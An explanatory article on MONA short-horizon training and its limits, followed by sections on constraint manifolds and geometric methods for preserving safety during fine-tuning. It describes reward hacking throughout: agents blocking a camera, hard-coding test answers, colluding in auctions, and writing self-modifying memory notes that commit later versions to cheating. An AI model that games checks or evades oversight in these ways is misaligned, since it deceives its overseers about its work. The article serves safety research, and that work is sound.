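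The game is small enough to calculate the best policy for any horizon directly, so this part of the work involved no trial and error. With exact approval and a horizon of one move, the agent did the intended task. As the horizon grew, it began to block the camera, first from starting positions where the hack led to reward quickly and eventually from every starting position.

Farquhar and colleagues then added random errors to the approval, to imitate a poor overseer. With a very short horizon, the agent now often failed to push in any box, and it had to look further ahead to make up for the bad advice. The horizon at which hacking began hardly changed. The range of safe and useful horizons therefore narrowed at the short end but did not disappear. Lindner told Filan that the remaining range was, as a rough example, five to fifteen moves, and that the errors did much less harm than expected.

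Lindner acknowledged that random errors are a mild test. A hack usually requires a particular sequence of unusual moves, and random mistakes are unlikely to favour all of them. But people's mistakes have patterns. For example, an overseer who consistently favoured having a box in front of the camera could reward the first half of the hack every time. Lindner thought such a bias unlikely but considered the question open.

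An agent trained without any approval hacked less than one trained with very noisy approval, so poor approval can be worse for safety than none. However, the agent without approval needed a longer horizon to achieve anything.

In another variation, the grid held four partly see-through boxes, and the number needed to block the camera varied from one to three. The more boxes the hack required, the longer the horizon could safely be. A larger grid did not change the overall pattern, because it lengthened the honest route as well as the hack. In practice nobody will know how long a hack is, so Farquhar and colleagues advise estimating it cautiously.

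Small neural networks trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, showed the same contrast over ten runs of each method. Those trained with ordinary RL learned to block the camera, while those trained using MONA with exact approval learned to push in one box.

MONA might prevent hacking by guiding the agent's exploration so that it seldom discovers the hack, or by stopping training from rewarding the hack once the agent has found it. To separate these effects, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA with a network that already hacked every time. The network unlearned the hack and learned the intended task in about as many steps as a new network would need. Guided exploration cannot explain this, since the agent already knew the hack. The team did only three runs, all with exact approval, but the results were similar. The paper includes no comparable test with a language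 model.

### An auction with no hack to prevent

Farquhar and colleagues also describe an environment that they left out of the main results. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each had a private limit for every auction, and the winner earned the difference between its limit and the price. The team set the limits so that each agent had the higher one in exactly half of the auctions.

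With MONA, the agents learned from one auction at a time. They started low and bid up to their limits, as the team had predicted. Agents trained with ordinary RL also ended up competing, although the team had expected them to collude, because agents that learned from the whole series could take turns winning for a penny. Some of these agents experimented with collusion by telling each other their limits, and others hinted at their limits through their opening bids. Both agents' rewards jumped when they cooperated, but they always went back to competing.

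Ordinary RL never settled on the hack in this experiment, so the experiment could not test MONA's protection. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training two agents at once over long episodes. Ordinary RL does not find every profitable scheme, and the main results come from environments where it did find one.

### Heath's extension

Farquhar and colleagues presented the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. A reader of their blog post asked for tests on tasks that had not been chosen for being hackable. They agreed that these tests would be valuable, but the core team had moved on to other projects. The team had published the code for the gridworld, so it was the easiest environment for others to extend.

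In March 2026, Heath, an independent researcher, confirmed the original team's analysis by reading the hacking rates from their released results, without repeating their training. Heath also replaced the exact approval with approval that a program learns from examples.

| Training | Hacked | Did the intended task | Neither | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL (released data) | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% | About 1 million |
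| MONA, exact approval (released data) | 0% | 99.9% | 0.1% | About 1 million |
| MONA, best learned approval (new run) | 0% | 11.9% | About 88% | 1,536 |

Learned approval is the more realistic case, because exact approval requires someone to have already solved the task properly. Heath trained two simple classifiers on sample episodes. One estimated the probability that a move belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the probability that it belonged to the hack. The approval was the first estimate minus the second. None of the versions with learned approval produced strong hacking.

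The zero in the last row could mean that the learned approval discouraged hacking, or that the agent had not yet learned to do much of anything. Hacking is harder than the intended task because the agent must block the camera and then push in two boxes. An agent that usually fails to push in even one box would hardly ever manage that, whatever its training rewarded.

Much longer training could separate the two explanations. The agent trained for about 1/650 as many steps as the agents in the released data, and with more training it might learn the task, the hack, or neither. A quicker check would be to stop an ordinary RL agent after the same 1,536 steps. If it didn't hack either, the absence of hacking could not be credited to the learned approval. Heath's main comparison is instead between the short run and two long ones. Heath acknowledges this problem and adds that most of the results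 come from single runs, which can vary even with the same settings.

The design also does not test MONA's main intended benefit, which is preventing hacks that the overseer cannot recognise. Building the second classifier requires knowing what the hack looks like, so even a long and successful run would not show whether learned approval works against a hack that nobody has identified.

### The state of testing in 2026

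The most relevant recent evidence from language models comes from a study of reward hacking, not of training horizons. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained a model to reply to people seeking counselling, with a second model scoring the replies. One version used a short-horizon method, in which training considered a single reply at a time. In the other, the model conversed with a simulated user, and the reward was the average score of all its replies. Some hacks appeared in both versions, such as asking several questions at once and presenting questions as a choice of options. Shortening the horizon to one reply would not have removed these hacks, because each of them raises the score of the reply it appears in.

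Heath's extension appears to be the only later experiment on MONA itself, and none of this work describes a laboratory using MONA to train a model for release. The evidence for the method still comes mainly from one toy world and two tasks, each with two steps, that used a 2024 language model. These experiments show that crediting early actions with later rewards can produce a multi-step hack, and that removing the credit can prevent it, at least when the overseer doesn't favour the hack's first step.

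Nobody has yet measured how much MONA would reduce performance on a long, realistic task. Its effect on models that reason at length before they answer is also unclear. The language-model agents in these experiments had no private space to work out a hack. Lindner told Filan that reasoning models would be worth studying further, because developers often reward only their final answers, and a model might learn to write misleading reasoning that helps it get a high reward.

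## How can a short-sighted agent still hack its objective?

MONA prevented multi-step hacking in all three test environments, but in each one the overseer did not favour the first part of the hack. An agent trained one step at a time can still hack within a single step, or win approval for the first part of a longer hack. It may also have aims that its training never rewarded. Developers can accidentally restore long-run incentives by how they choose among trained agents or by letting an agent rewrite itself.

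### Hacks that fit inside one step

In the test-writing experiment, some agents wrote a program that checked for each test input and returned the stored answer. Lindner told Filan that this happened more often under ordinary RL than under MONA, for unclear reasons. MONA doesn't prevent this hack, because the agent carries it out and is rewarded for it within the second step. The team discouraged it with the penalty of 0.002 per character of code.

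That fix works only if honest programs are short. Suppose hard-coding the answer to one test takes 30 characters. Hard-coding ten different tests then takes 300 characters and incurs a penalty of 0.6. If both programs pass every test, an honest program of 100 characters scores higher because its penalty is only 0.2, but one of 400 characters scores lower because its penalty is 0.8. The penalties that Farquhar and colleagues report for typical answers correspond to programs of 100 to 500 characters, so on these figures hard-coding would still have scored higher on the longer problems.

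Flattery is harder to fix, because the person giving the reward is the one who enjoys it. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a 2025 proposal by Liang and colleagues to show raters a simulation of what would follow from a chatbot's answer, so that a pleasing but wrong answer would lose its appeal. For an agent that acts over many steps, however, this makes approval depend on outcomes. That can bring back multi-step hacking, the problem MONA was meant to solve, as it did in the loan experiment. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to keep approval based on foresight and to tackle single-step hacks with *scalable oversight*, methods that help people judge work they could not assess unaided.

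### Where one step ends

Whether a hack takes one step or two depends partly on how the designer divides up the task. If the agent in the earlier numerical example submitted its tests and program together, the whole task would be one step. The total for that step would be 1.8 with weak tests and 1.5 with honest ones, so short-horizon training would teach the agent to write weak tests.

Larger steps also give the overseer more to check. If five steps are merged into one, the agent can still take all the same sequences of actions, but the overseer now has to judge each sequence as a single action.

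Most tasks have a natural step, such as one turn of a conversation or one request to a website. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, and safely smaller than any action that could do unacceptable harm by itself. Duration is a poor guide to the second limit, because one web request might load a page while another might empty a company's bank account. Farquhar and colleagues expect the limit to be a serious constraint for AI far more capable than people, and do not know how short the steps would have to be.

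In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are usually milder than multi-step ones, partly because the designer can choose steps with limited effects. They also argue that rewarding distant outcomes encourages an agent to acquire things useful for almost any goal, such as money or access, while a single-step hack is more likely to produce something useless. Lindner told Filan that multi-step hacks would probably be more severe and much harder to fix.

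This argument considers only what the hack does, not what the model learns from being rewarded for it. Heath cites work by Denison and colleagues in which language models progressed from flattery to subtler forms of reward tampering. If small hacks can teach a model to attempt worse ones, short steps limit the damage from each hack but not the damage from a learned tendency to hack. The MONA experiments cannot settle whether this happens, because they tested for hacking only on the task where the agent had learned it. It is therefore plausible that single-step hacks are milder in their immediate effects, but their effects on the model are largely untested.

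### An overseer fooled by the future they imagine

An overseer who gives non-myopic approval has to imagine an action's consequences, and may misjudge them. Filan raised with Lindner an argument that the AI researcher Richard Ngo made in 2020. In it, an AI is writing a book and receives approval one paragraph at a time. The overseer reads the first paragraph and imagines the rest of the book, including later chapters that contain propaganda in favour of AI. The overseer may find the propaganda persuasive, or may miss it and notice only that the book would sell. Either way, the first paragraph earns high approval, and training reinforces the first step of a plan that takes the whole book to carry out.

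The incentive theorem allows this kind of hacking. It rules out an incentive to control later states, but the agent still has an incentive to influence its present approval. Imagined later chapters affect the approval for the first paragraph, even though the real ones never do.

Ngo doubted that making the overseer's forecasts vaguer would avoid the problem. An overseer cannot fall for propaganda it does not foresee in any detail. But building a rocket may depend on choosing the right nuts and bolts months in advance, and an overseer with vague forecasts could not reward those choices either. This objection seems too strong, since an engineer can approve a bolt because it matches the drawing, without imagining the launch. But someone still has to judge the drawing, and that may take detailed foresight if the design is truly new.

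Lindner agreed that a policy like the one in Ngo's example could be optimal under short-horizon training, but thought training was much less likely to produce it. Training changes a model gradually, according to what earns more reward at each step. Lindner saw Ngo's example as starting with a model that already plans far ahead and has the goal of misleading its overseer.

Filan replied with a deliberately unrealistic story that doesn't require such a model. An AI designs chemicals, and by chance one of them is mildly toxic to the brain and makes people feel good. The overseer imagines taking it, feeling woozy and giving a thumbs-up, and so gives a thumbs-up now. A slightly stronger version would earn slightly more approval, so training could lead the AI towards the hack in small steps, each rewarded immediately. Lindner did not object to the story's logic, but said the question was how often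 an action that looks good now also happens to prepare a later hack.

Lindner added that imagining the future still offers some protection. A person would probably be suspicious if they watched a simulation of themselves taking the chemical and then approving of it, but might not be if they were asked for approval after taking it.

These failures are more likely if the overseer's mistakes have a common cause. Suppose a hack has five steps, each of which wins enough approval only if the overseer misjudges it, and the overseer gets one in ten judgements wrong. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of all five is one in 100,000. If all five have the same cause, such as a bias towards books that will sell, the chance could be close to one in ten. Lindner's reply is therefore convincing for plans that need several unrelated mistakes, but less so for plans that exploit one mistake repeatedly.

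### Goals that training did not reward

A model can also behave badly in ways that training didn't reward. Filan distinguished between behaviour that training rewards and behaviour that comes from a model's inclinations, where the model may have a bad goal but act well throughout training. Researchers often call these problems *outer* and *inner* misalignment. Lindner agreed that MONA mostly addresses outer misalignment.

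Training a model on one step at a time can still improve its long-range planning. If the overseer rewards actions for being useful next week, a model that can reason about next week will predict the overseer's approval better. This is true even though the training doesn't reward the model for carrying out a long-range plan of its own.

Two models might both write thorough tests, one because the overseer approves of them and the other to build a good record, which it expects will help it gain wider access to its developer's computers. Both earn a reward of 0.9 in the first step, so that reward doesn't favour either model. If the second model wrote weak tests as part of its plan, it would earn only 0.8, and training would make that behaviour less likely. Training therefore discourages long-term plans that reduce approval now, but not those that call for good behaviour until training is over.

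A model can acquire such a goal by learning to pursue something that was only correlated with reward in training, like the AI in Salib's example that came to collect keys it didn't need. It can also acquire one through developers' deliberate work on its personality. Farquhar and colleagues note that a model successfully given a "character" may pursue hacks that its reinforcement learning did not directly encourage.

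In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues answer that reinforcement learning with MONA gives the agent no incentive to pursue such plans. They concede that the kind of agent that does well in training might also think such plans are a good idea. They call the worry reasonable but do not consider this outcome inevitable, and they think developers have finer control over how an AI relates to its future selves than anyone has over how people relate to theirs.

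Whether a model can still hack its objective after MONA depends on what it was like before. Developers cannot rely on short-horizon training to remove long-term goals that a model already has. The published experiments provide little evidence about such models, because they tested for one known hack, and a model with long-term goals might behave normally until it was deployed.

### Selecting among short-sighted agents

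Even if every agent is trained with a short horizon, the process that chooses among them may have a longer one. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike demonstrated this with very small learning programs in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). They call an incentive *hidden* if a learner behaves as though it did not exist, and *revealed* if the learner would learn to act on it. Changing the training method can reveal an incentive even when the reward stays the same.

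Their test was based on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if they cooperate. Here the learner plays against its own previous action, with these rewards:

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating at the current step but lowers the next step's reward by 1. A learner that maximizes only its present reward should always defect, which earns it −0.5 per step, while always cooperating would earn 0. Cooperation is harmless in itself, but in this test it shows that the learner is responding to later rewards it was supposed to ignore.

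With a discount factor of 0 and a simple training method, the learners almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners at once. It regularly replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of learners from the best-scoring 20%, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often cooperated.

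The reason is that training and selection pull in opposite directions. A learner that cooperates with a steady probability p earns, on average,

p − 0.5p − 0.5 = (p − 1)/2

per step. Its own training lowers p, because defecting always pays more at once. Selection raises p, because learners that cooperate more have better scores. Larger populations made cooperation more common, since they were more likely to include an unusually cooperative learner for selection to copy. More frequent selection had the same effect.

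Cooperation appeared even when selection happened after every step and was based on only one reward. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so its current reward already includes the benefit. Selection can therefore favour a long-term strategy without measuring rewards over a long period.

Krueger and colleagues found a similar effect without any selection. They trained a Q-learning agent with a discount factor of 0, and in three of five runs it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. The agent mostly defected after defecting, which earned −0.5, or cooperated after cooperating, which earned 0. Its value estimates therefore did not clearly reflect that defecting always earns a higher immediate reward. The agent could not see its previous action, which made this error more likely. A language model that can read its task history should be less prone to it,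 but the result shows that a discount factor of 0 does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender that could become more accurate by changing its audience. Population-based training made the recommender's accuracy rise faster, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that the problem may not show up in weak systems.

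### Keeping the version with the highest score

Krueger and colleagues' experiments are old and small, but the logic extends to any process that makes several versions of an agent and keeps those with the highest scores. Suppose a developer uses MONA to train 100 versions of the test-writing agent, and by chance five write weak tests. The developer ranks the versions by total reward, which is 1.8 for weak tests and 1.5 for honest ones. If each round replaces the bottom 20 versions with copies of the top 20, selection increases the number that write weak tests from 5 to 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and then all 100 in six rounds.

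In practice, further MONA training between rounds would work against this, because weak tests earn 0.1 less in the first step. The outcome would depend on the amount of training. But the total reward can shape the population even if no individual agent is trained on it.

Developers can also do this by hand, for example by trying many training settings and keeping those that produce the highest total. Farquhar and colleagues say they chose settings under which both methods worked and did not tune them to maximise a particular quantity.

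Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called *context swapping*, in which learners rotate through copies of the environment, so that one learner's preparation benefits the next learner instead. A developer could adapt this by having each version write programs for tests that another version wrote. A version that writes weak tests but receives honest ones then scores 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, while one that writes honest tests but receives weak ones scores 0.9 + 1.0 = 1.9. Writing honest tests adds 0.1 to a version's score whatever tests it receives, so selection now favours honesty.

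Context swapping brought cooperation close to its original level in most of Krueger and colleagues' simple tests. But cooperation still reached 20% in some cases with only ten learners and selection after every step, and context swapping did not work well for the news recommender. For coding agents, it would be safer to choose among versions using hidden tests that none of them can influence. Even then, repeated selection could favour versions that exploit flaws in those tests.

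### One edit that commits every later version

Self-modification can turn a multi-step plan into a single action. Suppose the test-writing agent can add notes to a memory that it reads before each task. It writes a note telling itself to test ten variants of the simplest case and then return the expected answer. Later versions of the agent still have to write the tests and the program, but the earlier version has already made the decision to cheat.

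In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could reason about its goals and its own construction, then take a single action that commits its future selves to serving those goals. A commenter compared MONA to an economic model in which each generation acts in its own interest but can constrain the next. The MONA team replied that they hoped for little conflict between an agent's successive generations, because the overseer is meant to make long-term plans possible, but that a bad enough overseer could cause some.

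Writing the note also avoids the immediate loss that discouraged weak tests in the original example, because the lower test scores come in later tasks. Only the overseer's disapproval of the note itself can discourage the agent from writing it. If MONA training continues, it will penalise later versions for following the note, but an agent already in use will receive no such penalty.

Suppose the overseer bases approval on the agent's expected score. The note lowers the test reward by 0.1 and raises the program reward by 0.4, for a net gain of 0.3 per task, or 300 over 1,000 tasks. An overseer who forecasts the score correctly but does not ask how the agent will achieve it would give the note very high approval. Because the note affects so many later tasks, even a small flaw in the measured reward can dominate the overseer's judgement.

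Rewarding an edit for how well the edited agent performs in a trial is no better. Approval would again depend on outcomes, and the agent would have an incentive to propose edits that do well in the trial. A developer can still require a trial before installing an edit, as long as the result is not used to reward the agent for proposing it, either in training or in later rounds of selection.

A safer overseer would read the edit, work out how it would change the agent's behaviour across a range of tasks, and approve only changes whose purpose and methods they understood. This is easy when the edit is a plain-English note to write ten trivial tests, much harder when it is a new planning program, and harder still when it is a change to the model's weights.

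Filan's earlier example of an AI that hands its task to a separate optimising program shows why checking the purpose is not enough. Lindner said that approving of the program because it has the right target makes the present approval depend on the reward for its later outcomes, and had no general way to prevent this. Filan considered forbidding the AI from creating optimisers, but thought the rule would be hard to apply because so many things count as optimisers, including, in a sense, talking with friends.

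The overseer also has to consider whether the developer can undo the edit. Suppose an edit would improve each of the next 1,000 tasks by 0.01, but has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that instead costs 0.5 per task. If the developer would notice the flaw after ten tasks and reverse the edit, its expected value is about

0.95 × 1,000 × 0.01 − 0.05 × 10 × 0.5 = 9.25

If nobody could reverse it, the expected value would be

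0.95 × 1,000 × 0.01 − 0.05 × 1,000 × 0.5 = −15.5

The same edit is worth approving in one case but not the other, yet an overseer who judged it only by its effect on the next task would see no difference between the two cases.

The overseer should judge edits that affect oversight more strictly. If an edit stops the agent from recording its later changes, the overseer should count against it any harmful change that would then be missed. The overseer should disapprove of such an edit even if the edited agent would perform better on every ordinary task.

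It also helps if the agent proposes an edit in one step and someone else installs it later, after a review. MONA then gives the agent no incentive to propose an edit for the rewards it would bring after installation, unless the approval already reflects those rewards. The agent can still hack the proposal step by making a bad edit look good. But if the agent can install the edit immediately, shorter steps offer little protection, because a change that takes a second to make can affect everything the agent does afterwards.

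### Why there is no general guarantee

A shorter horizon can make hacking more likely, as a small decision problem devised by Farquhar and colleagues shows. In it, an agent that looks one step ahead takes the upper path and earns 91, while one that looks two steps ahead takes the lower path and loses 91.

Suppose the large final reward on the upper path comes from a hack. The one-step agent completes the hack without seeking it, because it has no further choices after the first step. The two-step agent avoids the hack, and an agent that looks three steps ahead pursues it deliberately. Because lengthening the horizon from one step to two prevents the hack here, a proof that shorter horizons are always safer would have to exclude environments like this one.

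An agent can also carry out a hack that is longer than its horizon. Farquhar and colleagues point out that if the preparation happens to earn a high reward, the agent can complete it by accident. It may then be close enough to the payoff to pursue the rest on purpose. For example, a ten-step hack might need only three steps of planning if the first seven already earn a high reward.

A guarantee is possible under the stronger assumption that every hack includes at least one necessary step that earns less immediate reward, including approval, than some available alternative. An agent that always chooses the action with the highest immediate reward will never take that step, so it will never complete a hack. The overseer does not have to recognise the hack, but must disapprove of one of its necessary steps strongly enough to outweigh any immediate reward. Developers cannot check that this is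 true of every possible hack, because they do not know what the hacks are.

Without such a guarantee, Farquhar and colleagues fall back on their argument that an agent is unlikely to stumble on a hack it isn't searching for. That argument is much less persuasive for an agent that can edit itself, because such an agent may need to stumble on only one attractive edit.

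## What is a constraint manifold?

In robotics, a *constraint manifold* is a smooth surface that represents the situations that are safe for a robot. Engineers let the robot move only along this surface so that it can keep learning at work without hitting anything. Constraint manifolds belong to a family of safeguards that make some actions and changes unavailable, whereas short-horizon training changes what an agent gains from a harmful action or edit but still leaves it possible. Researchers have since applied the same geometry to changes in a model's weights, and some writers on language-model agents use the term for any set of permitted actions.

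### A surface made of safe states

Robots usually learn in a simulator, because trial and error can break a real machine. No simulator is exact, so robots would benefit from more training in the real world. But many methods for safe reinforcement learning produce a safe policy only at the end of training and allow accidents along the way. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called ATACOM that aims for safety at every step. The learner can propose any action, and ATACOM converts it into a safe one before it reaches the motors.

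Suppose a robot moves along a line towards a wall at position 0. Its position s is negative on the safe side, so the safety rule is s ≤ 0. More generally, a rule has the form k(s) ≤ 0, where s is the robot's state and k(s) is positive whenever the robot breaks the rule.

An inequality like this describes a whole region. To turn it into an equation, Liu and colleagues add a *slack variable* μ, which is never negative and measures how much room is left:

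k(s) + μ = 0

For the wall, this becomes s + μ = 0, so μ is the distance to the wall. The pairs (s, μ) that satisfy the equation form a straight line, which is the constraint manifold. With several rules, each has its own slack variable, and the solutions usually form a curved surface. A robot on this surface is safe, because k(s) cannot be positive when μ is zero or positive.

To stay on a surface, the robot must move in directions *tangent* to it, meaning directions that run along the surface at that point. Liu and colleagues describe the robot's motion by

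ṡ = f(s) + G(s)u_s

where ṡ is the rate at which the state changes, f(s) is the part that happens without any command, u_s is the command to the motors and G(s) is the command's effect. The slack variable has an artificial command of its own, u_μ:

μ̇ = α(μ)u_μ

The function α is zero when μ is zero and grows with μ. The slack therefore changes more slowly as it approaches zero, and it never reaches zero.

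The robot stays on the surface if the two commands together keep k(s) + μ constant:

ψ + J_u [u_s, u_μ] = 0

Here ψ is the rate at which the robot's uncommanded motion changes k(s), and the matrix J_u contains the effects of the two commands. ATACOM solves this equation with

[u_s, u_μ] = −J_u†ψ − λJ_u†c + B_u u

where c stands for k(s) + μ, λ is a positive constant, u is the learner's proposed action, and J_u† is the pseudoinverse of J_u, which plays the role of an inverse for a matrix that may not have one. The first term cancels the uncommanded drift. The second is zero on the surface and pulls the robot back if an error has carried it off. The third turns the learner's proposal into motion along the surface, because the columns of B_u are the directions in which c does not change.

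In the wall example, suppose the robot moves only when commanded and α(μ) = μ. If the learner asks for a speed of 1 towards the wall, the robot's actual speed is

μ / √(1 + μ²)

This is 0.95 at a distance of 3, 0.71 at a distance of 1, and 0.10 at a distance of 0.1. The robot slows as it approaches the wall and never touches it.

Commands to back away from a boundary shrink by the same factor, so a robot that reaches the boundary has difficulty leaving it. Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026) fix this in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* by scaling down only the actions that bring the robot closer to breaking a rule.

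### What the guarantee assumes

Liu and colleagues prove that the squared size of c never grows under this controller. A robot that starts on the surface stays there, and one that starts close enough returns to it. The proof assumes smooth constraint functions and a known model of the robot in which commands have a linear effect. The robot must also be able to influence each rule whose limit it has reached independently of the others, so it cannot be at the limit of more rules than it has controls. Its motors must be strong enough to carry out the safe command. If the model is slightly wrong but the error is bounded, the violations are bounded too.

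The rules also have to allow for momentum. If the motors control acceleration instead of speed, no command can change the robot's position immediately, so a rule about position alone takes effect too late. Liu and colleagues replace it with a rule about position and velocity together, which lowers the permitted approach speed as the robot nears the wall. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for groups of robots by adding the braking distance to the gap that each robot must keep. Policies trained with three agents and three obstacles stayed almost perfectly safe with up to 21 agents or 21 obstacles.

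In their main test, Liu and colleagues had a robot arm play air hockey under 21 constraints, which kept its joints within their limits and the arm clear of the table. After training in a simulator, the arm scored on 87% of its attempts there but only 12% on the real table. It then practised on the real table for 3,000 attempts, or about 24 hours, which raised its success rate to 71%. A conventional planning program had a success rate of 30%. The largest constraint violation in the evaluations was close to zero.

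The guarantee is weaker in practice than in theory. In simulated air hockey with an accurate model, the arm broke at least one rule in 0.1% of training episodes, mainly because the controller acted only 50 times a second and the arm did not follow its commands exactly. Violations became more common when the model overestimated how fast the arm could move.

### How small steps leave the surface

A controller that acts at intervals moves in short straight lines. The surface is usually curved, so each step along a tangent ends slightly off it.

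Take a point on a circle of radius 1, and suppose the constraint is that the radius must stay at 1. A tangent step of length h is at right angles to the radius r, so by Pythagoras's theorem the new radius is √(r² + h²). Each step adds h² to the square of the radius. After 100 steps of length 0.1,

r² = 1 + 100 × 0.1² = 2

and the radius is 1.41. The first step changed it by only 0.005, which would be easy to dismiss as a rounding error.

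The result depends on how one takes the steps. The total distance is 10 in every row below.

| Procedure | Final radius |
|---|---|
| 100 steps of 0.1, with a new tangent each time | 1.41 |
| 1,000 steps of 0.01, with a new tangent each time | 1.05 |
| 100 steps of 0.1, all in the first tangent direction | 10.05 |
| 100 steps of 0.1, with a new tangent each time and half the excess radius removed after each step | 1.005 |

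Smaller steps help, and so does a pull back towards the circle, which the second term in ATACOM's controller provides. The worst procedure by far is to work out the safe direction once and keep using it.

### From a robot's position to a model's weights

The same geometry applies when the moving point is a model's weights instead of a robot's position. Training moves the weights along a *gradient*, the direction that improves some score fastest. To keep another quantity constant, one can remove the part of each update that would change it.

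Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do this for an agent that earns reward but must keep its expected total cost below a limit. Let g_r be the gradient of the reward and g_c the gradient of the cost. The part of the update that leaves the cost alone is

g_r − (g_r·g_c / ‖g_c‖²) g_c

Suppose a model has two weights, with g_r = (3, 1) and g_c = (1, 1). Then g_r·g_c is 4 and ‖g_c‖² is 2, so subtracting 2 × (1, 1) from g_r gives (1, −1). A small step in this direction raises one weight and lowers the other, and the two effects on the cost cancel. The reward still rises, but only a fifth as much as with the full update.

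Fan and colleagues add a second term that moves the agent towards the surface where the cost exactly equals the limit. This term lowers the cost if the agent is over the limit and raises it if the agent is under, because allowing more cost can often increase the reward. They prove, for problems with finitely many states and actions, that if every policy that would be best without the limit exceeds it, then every best policy within the limit has a cost exactly equal to it. A designer who caps some kind of harm should therefore expect a well-trained agent to go right up to the cap. If the measure of harm misses anything, the true harm will exceed the cap.

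### Can fine-tuning keep to safe directions?

*Fine-tuning* is further training that adapts a model to a particular task. It can make a model more willing to help with harmful requests, even if the new training data are harmless. Several research groups have tried to prevent this by keeping the updates away from the directions that matter for safety.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, compute two gradients at each training step. One improves the model at its new task, and the other makes it more likely to refuse a single sample request, "How can I bypass safety checks?" If the two conflict, the method removes the safety gradient's main directions from the task gradient. About ten directions are enough per block of weights. In a Llama model, the top ten accounted for 85% of the safety gradient's strength, compared with 45% for mathematics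 and 35% for code.

As a severe test, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 100 harmful questions and answers, then measured how often each complied with harmful instructions.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | With safety directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 1.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 24.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 12.4% |

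The restriction reduced performance on useful tasks very little. Fine-tuning the Llama model on mathematics with the restriction raised its accuracy from 76.7% to 84.7%, compared with 84.9% without it. However, the method preserves only the safety a model already has, so Mistral still complied with almost a quarter of the harmful instructions.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much safety can fall at each step. The limit grows with the square of the step size and with the curvature of the safety measure, much like the h² that each step adds on the circle. Their method has no term designed to pull the model back after safety falls.

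Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, are more pessimistic. They consider ordinary fine-tuning that happens to start at right angles to the safety-sensitive directions. If θ* is the starting point and g the gradient of the task's loss there, the weights after a short training time t are

θ(t) = θ* − tg + (t²/2)(∇g)g + …

The first-order term, −tg, has almost no component along the sensitive directions. But the gradient changes as the weights move, and the t² term describes how this bends the path. If the path bends towards the sensitive directions, movement along them grows as t². The damage to safety grows as the square of that movement, or t⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16.

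This result holds only early in training, and it assumes that the damage is concentrated in a few directions and that the path bends towards them. Springer and colleagues' main experiments support the first assumption. They also found that when training changed all the weights, datasets that harmed safety usually moved the weights further along those directions. The relationship was unclear for low-rank adaptation, a popular form of fine-tuning that takes less compute. These experiments did not test the fourth-power growth.

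Springer and colleagues say that existing defences address only the start of training. This criticism is fair for methods that set the safe directions once, like the procedure that ended at a radius of 10.05, but less so for the method of Zhang and colleagues, which recomputes them at every step. Springer and colleagues acknowledge that continually updated projections might avoid the problem.

A different objection is that there may be no separate safety directions to protect. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested five open models. They found the main directions in which each model's weights had changed during safety training. Then they fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems mixed with 20% harmful examples, and removed those directions from the resulting update. Harmfulness and mathematical ability declined together, whereas only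 harmfulness should have declined if the directions were specific to safety. Removing random directions reduced harmfulness about as quickly and did less damage to mathematical ability. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety is entangled with everything else the model learns.

The two findings may be compatible. Ponkshe and colleagues used one fixed set of directions to filter a finished update, while Zhang and colleagues recalculated the directions as the model changed. The evidence so far suggests that a model has safe directions at each moment of training, but that these change as the model does, just as the tangent to a circle changes direction from point to point. If so, developers could not find one permanent set of safe directions and lock it.

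Even the local directions protect only the behavior used to compute the safety gradient, which here is refusing harmful requests. An update could leave refusals intact and still make the model more willing to tamper with its tests. Projection also needs a gradient, so it does not apply to an agent that edits its own code or prompts.

### Permitted actions in agent software

Writers on agent software often use "constraint manifold" more loosely. Cao, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The Auton Agentic AI Framework*, describe a design for business agents that query databases and call online services. Each safety rule is a test c_i that gives an action a 1 for a pass or a 0 for a fail. The constraint manifold C is the set of actions that pass every test:

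C = { a : c_i(a) = 1 for every i }

One test might allow only commands that read a database, and another might block personal data from leaving the company. The set of allowed actions need not be smooth, and it has no tangent directions. But as with the robot's surface, the agent cannot act outside it.

Cao and colleagues define the safe policy by rescaling. Forbidden actions get a probability of zero, and the probabilities of the permitted actions are divided by their total so that they again add up to 1:

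π_safe(a) = π_raw(a) / (total π_raw of all permitted actions), for a in C

This keeps the agent's preferences among permitted actions. If it was twice as likely to choose one permitted action as another, it still is.

The same design includes a three-level scheme for self-improvement, in which each level supplies data for the next. At the first level, the agent analyses its failures and stores written lessons, which it retrieves for similar tasks. At the second, developers fine-tune the model on its own successful reasoning. At the third, reinforcement learning lets the model discover strategies absent from its training data.

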